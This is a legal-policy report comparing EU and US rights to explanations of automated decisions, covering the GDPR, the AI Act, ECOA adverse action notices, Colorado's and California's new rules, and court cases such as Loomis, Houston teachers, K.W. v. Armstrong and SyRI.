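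If the lender had refused the loan applicant by an automated decision in the EU, it could not answer her request by sending her the model's weights. The lender might tell her that the tool used her debts, her payment record and her time in her job, and that she would have scored 52 instead of 33 without the missed payment. She could understand this without training in statistics, and she could dispute it, for example by showing that the bank's own error made the payment late.

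The Court's reasoning favours this kind of answer because it ties the explanation to how the person will use it. Article 22 lets her put her case to a human being, and she will do so in words. A formula may be the most complete account of how the tool reached its score, but she cannot tell from it what to dispute. A statement in plain words also commits the lender in Schauer's sense, so she can compare the lender's other decisions with it.

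But plain words are harder to check than a formula. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. The Court did require faithful explanations, since the controller must describe what it "actually applied". It also held that if the real assessment differed from the result disclosed to CK, the firm would have to explain the difference to her. Neither duty lets her check whether the explanation is true.

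The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow the affected person to verify it. The Court of Justice answered mainly by pointing to her right to see her personal data. That right lets her check what data went into the tool, which helps if the missed payment belongs on someone else's file, but not how the tool got from correct data to a score. To check that, she would need something like the formula and the comparison cases on the expert's list, and the firm can ask an authority or court to decide whether she may have them.

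She might still get them, because a national court can order full or partial disclosure. The Court's holding that a formula is not enough by itself does not bar anyone from having one. Otherwise, she depends on officials to check for her. They may be better at it than she would be, and the GDPR empowers data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need from controllers. But someone first has to persuade an authority to investigate, and CK's experience with the City of Vienna suggests that this can be difficult even with a court ruling.

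A counterfactual can be equally hard to check. The applicant could build up six months of punctual payments, apply again and see whether she passes, but by then the lender may have fitted a new model. A true counterfactual can also leave out other factors that affected the score. The lender might correctly tell her that she would have passed with smaller debts, without saying that her age had also lowered her score. Under paragraph 61 she should at least learn that the tool used her age, but not necessarily how much it affected her score.

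### Decisions that people make with a tool's help

The GDPR right is also limited in scope. If a loan officer weighs the score with the rest of the applicant's file and makes her own decision, that decision is not based solely on automated processing. *SCHUFA* helps applicants only when the officer simply follows the score. The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22, so it is unclear whether it extends to other decisions.

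Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), a briefing by the international law firm Gibson Dunn, includes credit scoring, recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control among the listed uses. Article 86 excludes one group of listed systems, those that help run critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic.

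A person can ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and if she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The applicant could therefore ask how much the score counted and why the loan officer agreed with it. An explanation of the tool alone would not be enough, because the officer's reasons are part of the decision.

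The AI Act does not make clear how much the officer must rely on the score before Article 86 applies. The article requires only that the decision was taken on the basis of the output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. A bank could cite the recital to argue that it owes no explanation if the score was one consideration among many.

Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR in other ways. It covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition leaves out software that merely follows rules written by people. The lender that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income would fall outside Article 86, but the GDPR would still cover the refusal if software applied the rule automatically. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR therefore governs most fully automated refusals, and Article 86 mainly adds protection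 when a person has made the decision with a tool's help.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and applies only to high-risk systems. The criticism is fair in cases like CK's, where the GDPR already gives her the stronger right. It is less convincing where benefits offices, employers and banks leave the final decision to a member of staff, because the GDPR's duty to explain may not apply to those decisions.

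The content of an Article 86 explanation is also open to dispute. A deployer could try to satisfy the article with a general remark that a score "supported" its decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which supports BEUC's view. The Court relied on the same purpose when it interpreted Article 15 of the GDPR, so it may well read Article 86 similarly.

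Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly, but the deployer needs this information for its own explanations, especially if it bought the tool and has never seen the model. Human oversight under Article 14 depends on much the same information.

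### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR.

| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | In application since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | General start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but practical effect uncertain |
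| AI Act Article 13 and most other duties for Annex III systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Proposed change to GDPR Article 22 | Not law |

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 to delay requirements of the AI Act, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that industry groups supported the delay, and some wanted a longer one, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, but the final version has fixed dates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which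 represents the member states, on 29 June. The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, apart from one provision on guidelines. These sections include Article 13 and Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in Chapter IX. Provisions without a special date apply from 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page. Going by the text, the right to an explanation was therefore not postponed with the other duties.

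People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It applies to "high-risk" systems, but the rule in Article 6 that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers credit scoring because Annex III lists it. A bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

The bank has a second argument under Article 111. As amended, the article applies the AI Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, so, read literally, a bank using a credit-scoring tool today would not have to give Article 86 explanations even after December 2027, unless the tool's design changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the compliance deadline is 2 August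 2030.

Such a broad exemption would be hard to reconcile with its purpose. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption is meant to give developers time and let them keep selling an unchanged model without new requirements or certification. Explaining a refusal to a customer doesn't require certifying or redesigning a product. But the exemption refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, not only to the rules on product design, so the bank's argument is serious. Until a court or legislators settle the matter, an applicant can cite Article 86 but should not count on it. She may not even know she has reason to ask, because the duty to tell her about the tool has been postponed.

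The proposed change to the GDPR is in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It also wanted to let them rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. These changes would have made full automation easier to justify, but would not in themselves have removed the duty to explain the result.

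Member states were reluctant to change Article 22. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise appeared to have removed the proposed changes. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on the wider bill on 21 October in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still had to negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, as White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording of Article 22 therefore still applies. Any later change could also affect who is entitled to an explanation, because Articles 13 to 15 define the decisions they cover by referring to Article 22.

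## What must people be told in the United States?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation. How much people can find out about a decision that affects them depends on the kind of decision and the state they live in. Refused loan applicants are better placed than most, because Congress has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, whether or not they use software. Rejected job candidates and tenants have much less to rely on. New rules covering such decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027.

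### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires a lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant to give her a statement of its reasons. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an individual customer's account and making the account's terms worse. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. Those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders usually give the reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice.

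The lender has to send the applicant its reasons, or at least tell her how to get them, even if she doesn't complain. It has the same duty when a loan officer decides without software. An American applicant therefore doesn't have to show that a tool made the decision alone, which is often the hardest part of a claim under the GDPR.

Suppose the lender's tool gave the applicant a score of 33 mainly because of her debts, her missed payment and her short time in her job. The lender might write to her in several ways:

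| Reason in the letter | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| "Your application did not meet our internal standards." | No. Regulation B expressly treats this as insufficient. |
| "You did not reach the score we require." | No, for the same reason. |
| "Your credit history was unsatisfactory." | Probably not. It is too vague to tell her about the missed payment, and it leaves out her debts and her job. |
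| "Your total debts are too high, you missed a payment in the last six months, and you have been in your job for only a short time." | Yes, provided that these factors did the most to lower her score. |

The condition in the last row matters because a clear and specific letter is still unlawful if it gives the wrong reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, gave an example in Circular 2023-03, a guidance document for officials who enforce the law. If a model refuses someone because of his profession, the lender has to name the profession. It would probably break the law by citing "insufficient projected income", even if it believes that people in that profession will earn too little (CFPB, 2024).

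Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal, but a lender cannot just tick the closest one. A lender that considers only bank references, for example, should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. The CFPB applied the same approach to purchase data. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the credit card company CompuCredit of limiting the credit of customers who used merchants such as pawn shops and night clubs. A lender that did this would probably have to name the type of business, because "purchasing history" would not be specific enough.

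Under ECOA, the lender must explain its decision but does not have to justify it by saying how night clubs relate to repaying a debt. Regulation B's official commentary requires the lender to disclose the factor it actually used, even when the applicant cannot see how that factor predicts repayment. The CFPB thought this made specific reasons all the more important, because an applicant cannot guess a factor that has no obvious link to her finances. The lender also does not have to tell her how much each factor counted, or whether she would have passed without the missed payment.

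A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires some factors to be ranked. If the lender used a credit score from her credit report, it must tell her the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally up to four, in order of importance. These factors explain the credit agency's score, but the lender may have refused her for other reasons, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA.

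The FCRA also applies to employers, landlords and insurers, but only when they act on a consumer report, meaning a file supplied by a company that collects information about people. An employer that scores candidates from their application forms alone does not have to notify them under the FCRA.

### Opacity is no excuse

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender can therefore use a black-box model only if it has a reliable way to find out which factors led to each refusal. Lenders have several methods for this, but the methods do not always identify the same factors.

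The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Circular 2023-03 built on the earlier one and may no longer reflect the CFPB's policy either. But neither circular created the duty to give reasons, because CFPB circulars are policy statements that, by their own terms, impose no legal requirements on lenders. The statute requires specific reasons, Regulation B and its commentary require accurate ones, and none of these texts makes an exception for complicated models.

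The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement. A lender with an inscrutable model has less reason to fear a CFPB investigation than it had in 2023. But a state attorney general or another federal regulator could still investigate, and applicants can sue under ECOA.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes three changes that took effect on 21 July. They narrow the rule against discouraging people from applying, restrict credit programmes aimed at particular groups, and remove the "effects test". None of them alters the duty to give reasons.

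Removing the effects test limits what an applicant can do with those reasons. Under the test, she could challenge a neutral criterion that excluded many more women than men, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The CFPB now reads ECOA as allowing no such claim, except where a lender deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a trait such as sex or race.

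If the lender tells the applicant that it refused her partly because she had not been in her job long, she might suspect that this criterion counts against women who have taken time off to raise children. Under the effects test, that suspicion could have led to a case. Under the new rule, she also needs evidence of what the lender intended, which an adverse action notice will hardly ever contain. Cooley points out that state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still let people challenge unequal effects.

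### Colorado's notice describes the tool's role

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it in 2026 without ever putting it into practice. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official history of the new bill, records that legislators introduced it on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and that the governor had signed it by 14 May. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk, calls the new act decidedly narrower. The new act drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments, reasonable care and detailed consumer disclosures.

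The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a tool "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the tool's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The act therefore covers a loan officer's decision when she weighs a tool's score along with the rest of the file, as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act might. But insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms already count as complying, and most decisions by health care providers are exempt.

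Before using a tool in this way, the deployer must tell people about it, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision then goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it;
- simple instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
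- an explanation of her rights to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision.

The description of the tool's role need not include reasons. An employer could write: "We did not select you for an interview. An automated system scored your application, and a recruiter considered the score." This appears to meet the wording of the act, but the candidate would not know what had counted against her. If she asked for more, she might learn that the tool used her employment history and a test result. She could correct a wrong date in that history but not the score, because the act's right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

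The act mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only in its definition of human review. The employee who reviews the decision must have access to those factors, but the candidate who asked for the review has no right to see them, so she has to make her case without knowing them.

This gap matters less to the loan applicant because ECOA already requires the lender to give her reasons. Colorado lets a lender send a single letter if the federal notice also contains what the state act requires.

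Deployers can also withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the affected person that they have withheld something. Unlike under the GDPR, they don't have to let an authority or a court decide whether they can withhold it. The person can only ask the attorney general to look into the decision.

People cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce its notice duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature assumed the act would create work for 0.4 of a full-time employee in the attorney general's department, and budgeted $46,190 for it in 2026–27. With so few staff, the attorney general will probably pursue patterns of bad practice more often than problems with individual letters. People keep any rights they have under other laws, so a job candidate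 can still sue for discrimination, and someone who loses public benefits may be able to argue that the state denied them due process.

### Would Colorado's rules require reasons?

The act leaves the details of these letters to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August 2026. The draft would have made the description of the tool's role much more like an ECOA notice by requiring the deployer to state the principal reasons for the outcome specifically and accurately. If one of those reasons was a score, the deployer would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. For example, a landlord who charged a tenant a double deposit would have had to tell her that she scored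 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her rental history and credit score.

Under the same draft, a deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence on a decision would not comply with the act. The CFPB had taken this position on credit in 2022, and Colorado's draft extended it to jobs, housing and public benefits. An employer whose supplier could not explain why its tool rejected people would have to find another tool or stop using its output in decisions. The supplier would be under less pressure, because the draft only states that developers "should" provide instructions for working out the main factors, "as appropriate".

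The draft did not require reasons to be very specific. "Internal standards" was not specific enough, as under Regulation B, but "health condition information" was. A person given that reason would not know which condition the deployer meant, or whether its records about her were right.

It is debatable whether the attorney general can require deployers to give reasons. Under the act, he must "clarify and implement" a duty to describe the decision and the tool's role, and a deployer could argue that giving reasons would be a new duty. He could reply that the legislature also wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, and that a letter without reasons is hardly meaningful. His argument seems stronger to the extent that a tool's role includes what it contributed to the outcome. But a court could reasonably conclude that legislators who had just dropped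 detailed disclosures did not intend the attorney general to restore them.

The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the reasons requirement could change again before the rules are final. In response to the first draft, AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, welcomed the standards for when a federal credit notice is enough, while SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, wanted less prescriptive notices that fitted better with federal law. SIFMA also asked the attorney general to accept that a tool does not materially influence a decision when it only sorts cases for a person to review. That would be a large exception, because how a tool sorts a job application can decide its outcome.

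The US Chamber of Commerce objected to several parts of the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). One is the presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That is a fair point, but the candidate cannot know how the recruiter reached her conclusion. The employer can keep records, and the draft lets it rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

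Crenshaw also objects to naming every source of personal data, including the original sources behind a data broker's file. The Chamber would prefer categories such as "public records". Tracing each item could be a real burden for a large company with many suppliers. But a category would be little use to an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, because she needs to know whom to ask for a correction. The Chamber also worries that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little about the model, but a fraudster who submitted many applications might learn more.

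Consumer groups think the draft rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay for a public hearing on 26 October. At the hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July the same groups had asked the attorney general to cover more kinds of decision and to require risk assessments before anyone uses a tool. The attorney general may have little power to grant the second request, because legislators removed similar impact assessments in May.

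Businesses at the hearing also complained about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had apparently not published final rules by early December, less than a month before they are due to apply. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply after publication. So far his office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the office.

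*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had sued in April and that enforcement was suspended. The lawsuit challenged the 2024 act, which the legislature replaced a month after xAI sued. It is unclear how much of the case remains, or whether the suspension will affect the new duties in January.

### California's version of "logic"

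California's rules fall under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act required the state's regulator to write rules giving people, in the GDPR's phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. As under the GDPR, the rules apply only when a tool takes the place of a person.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's in *A view from DC*. A Californian business is covered only if its tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A tool does this unless a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A bank whose loan officers meet this test owes applicants nothing under the Californian rules, but Colorado's act would cover the same bank if the tool's score made a difference to the decision.

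Small organisations are also more likely to be exempt in California than in Colorado. California's rules apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's act has no size threshold and covers non-profit organisations.

When California's rules do apply, they require businesses to disclose more than the text of Colorado's act does. Before using the tool, the business must tell people which categories of personal data affect the output, how it will use that output, and what part any human will play. It must also describe how it would make the decision for someone who opts out of automation. Afterwards, an affected person can ask how the tool processed her data to produce its output. The answer includes the tool's parameters,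 the output, and how the business used it.

That comes close to the local explanation the loan applicant wanted when she asked why she scored 33, but it falls short of an ECOA notice in that she has to request it. Its usefulness will also depend on how businesses describe the parameters, since she would learn very little from a bare table of weights.

In California, a business must normally let people opt out of the tool or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception is that an employer or college can refuse both if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job or the course, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. For these decisions, the state accepts evidence of the tool's general performance instead of requiring a review of the individual case.

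California lists lending among the decisions its rules cover, but its privacy act exempts personal data that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes much of what a lender collects from someone who applies for a personal loan. A loan applicant in California may therefore get little from the state's new rules, and will still depend mainly on the adverse action notice that federal law requires. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act reaches various kinds of data that California exempts.

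## What have courts done when officials could not explain a system?

People who lose a state benefit, a public job or their liberty can make legal arguments against the state that a refused loan applicant cannot make against a bank. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking away life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Judges have long read this to mean that states must tell people the case against them and give them a real chance to answer it. European judges have made similar demands under administrative law and human rights law. But judges have disagreed about what officials must provide when they cannot explain a tool.

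### A secret score with written warnings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

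Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether his scores were accurate. An expert witness said the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record in the COMPAS report, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But it restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a score must also carry written warnings, including that:

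- the developer keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

These warnings give a judge reason to be careful, but no way to tell whether the score is too high or too low for the defendant in court. The rule about independent factors also leaves little use for the score. A judge does not need it when the other factors justify the sentence, and may not use it to justify a sentence that they don't support. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this, although he had named the tool among his reasons at the time.

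Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and had gotten few answers, but had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. She would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

### Scores that teachers could not check

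Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret from the teachers and the district. The district defined effectiveness by these scores and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district had told teachers in words how the method worked in general, how to read their reports and which pupils counted towards their scores. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that this was not enough. It followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director about its methods, but they could not find out whether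 the laboratory had made a mistake because their urine samples no longer existed.

The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert had also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Even when the district knew a score was wrong, it would not promptly correct it. A correction would have required the district to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

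In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a formula is not enough without an intelligible explanation. The Texas court held that people given a general explanation must also have a way to check the result. The two positions are compatible, because CK did not know why the phone company had refused her, whereas the teachers knew the district's criticism of them and wanted to know if it was true.

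The Texas court did not order SAS to reveal its software. It said that if due process does not allow a public body to make such important decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep its secrets. The court also rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too poor a measure to be lawful, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. Under this ruling, a district could use a mediocre measure, but probably not one that nobody could check.

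The court had only refused to dismiss the teachers' claim before trial, so its ruling was not a final judgment. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

### A simple formula that still needed explaining

Idaho's health department sets yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live outside institutions. An assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and software adds or subtracts a fixed sum for each answer. For 2011–12, the software started one woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making other changes. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, so the tool was an interpretable model.

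The people affected still could not tell why their budgets had fallen. According to the complaint, quoted by Courthouse News Service, the department had cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent without explanation. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the claimants, says the department first called its reasons trade secrets. The department later attached the calculation to its notices, but a list of sums does not show why an assessor gave different answers from the year before.

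In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the federal district court in Idaho rejected the department's third attempt at an adequate notice. The form let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change in someone's needs. If she had relied on another person's remark that a man now dressed himself more easily, the man would not know what to dispute. Judge Lynn Winmill wanted assessors to write down what they had relied on.

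Winmill also held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. The department had started with 3,512 records to build it, but the software could use only 733. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little money. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of them. Yet the department had never checked how many people received too little. An accurate explanation of each budget would not have made the tool reliable, so Winmill ordered a plan to improve it and test it regularly.

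He also ordered the department to draw up three other plans to make appeals workable. It had to define "health and safety", the legal standard for raising a budget, which had no written definition. It had to let people use the assessment booklet at hearings, which it had banned to protect the publisher's copyright. And it had to make sure that everyone had a competent helper, because a service coordinator had testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

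The state then agreed to replace the tool, aiming to do so within two years. It chose a new assessment after consulting a group that included the claimants' lawyers, but apparently nobody asked whether people could see the user's manual. The publisher refused to release it. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

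In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline after it decided on its own to delay the new tool. Judge Winmill ordered the department to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring, but refused to redesign the interim budget system. He wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements that reform whole state agencies.

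The lawsuit did protect people's budgets in the meantime, because they could keep the amount they had before the disputed tool if it was higher. But the long delay may have contributed to the Idaho legislature's decision in 2026 to cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million, which News From The States reported. Some lawmakers said that earlier pay rises had been meant partly for a new budget tool that never came into use.

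### European courts set conditions in advance

European public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use software. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues explain in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (2020) that this duty grows with an official's discretion. A university can justify awarding a degree by noting that the student passed every course, but it must say much more when it chooses one job candidate over another. French law also requires an authority that uses an algorithm to tell people, on request, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted the factors in their case, and what operations it carried out.

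In 2018 French legislators allowed officials to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. An amendment by the MP Paula Forteza, *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), required officials to control the algorithm well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how they had applied it to the person. Senators challenged the law, partly because they feared officials would hand their judgement over to software that writes its own rules.

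In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law but held that the duty to explain bars officials from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. They also may not rely solely on an algorithm if explaining how it works would reveal a protected secret. A French authority in Houston's position could therefore not have dismissed anyone based solely on SAS's scores.

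The word "solely" leaves a large gap, as it does in the GDPR. Universities that use algorithms to help rank applicants on Parcoursup, France's national admissions platform, do not have to tell applicants how they weighted each factor. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a student union's challenge to this exemption. The Conseil kept the exemption but required each university to publish its criteria after admissions ended and to say how far it had used algorithms. Applicants learn the general rules too late to use them that year. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's public rights defender, reports continuing doubts about how much people really contribute to "partially automated" decisions and about the explanations users receive.

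In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the education ministry's use of software to allocate teaching posts across the country. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could say why. In ruling no. 2270, discussed in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019), the court held that people must be able to know the rule an algorithm applies. It required the ministry to accompany the technical formula with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, so that citizens and judges can read it. The court treated the ministry's inability to explain the allocation as enough to invalidate the procedure.

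In ruling no. 8472 that December, the Council of State considered another allocation of teachers. It accepted that officials may use algorithms even for discretionary decisions, but it refused to let suppliers' confidentiality limit what people could learn about the algorithms. It reasoned that a company that supplies software for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. The court also required that a human be able to check and overrule the result.

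The Hague District Court went further in February 2020, when it refused to give effect to the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag people whom officials might investigate for benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. The judges therefore could not tell whether SyRI used simple rules or deep learning, or whether it unfairly singled out poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. They held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI only suggested whom to investigate, so the court ruled without waiting for anyone to lose a benefit.

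### Why the outcomes differed

| System | What people could not find out | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores, Wisconsin | How the tool weighted factors | Due process | Sentence upheld, with warnings in future |
| Disability budgets, Idaho | Why a budget had fallen | Due process | Specific reasons, testing and a better tool |
| Teacher scores, Houston | Whether a score was correct | Due process | Claim survived and the district settled |
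| Administrative algorithms, France | No particular system at issue | Constitutional review | Law upheld, with limits on sole reliance |
| Teaching posts, Italy | How the software allocated posts | Administrative law | Allocation procedure invalid |
| Fraud detection, Netherlands | The risk model and its indicators | Right to private life | Legislation without effect |

The judges who accepted warnings believed that a person had made the decision for reasons other than the score. Houston's school district argued, as Wisconsin had, that its score was only one factor. The Texas court said it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would disregard the score the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. It looked at the district's targets, while the Wisconsin court relied mainly on what the sentencing judge said about his own reasoning. The cases were also at different stages. The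 Texas case had not gone to trial, so the court had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour.

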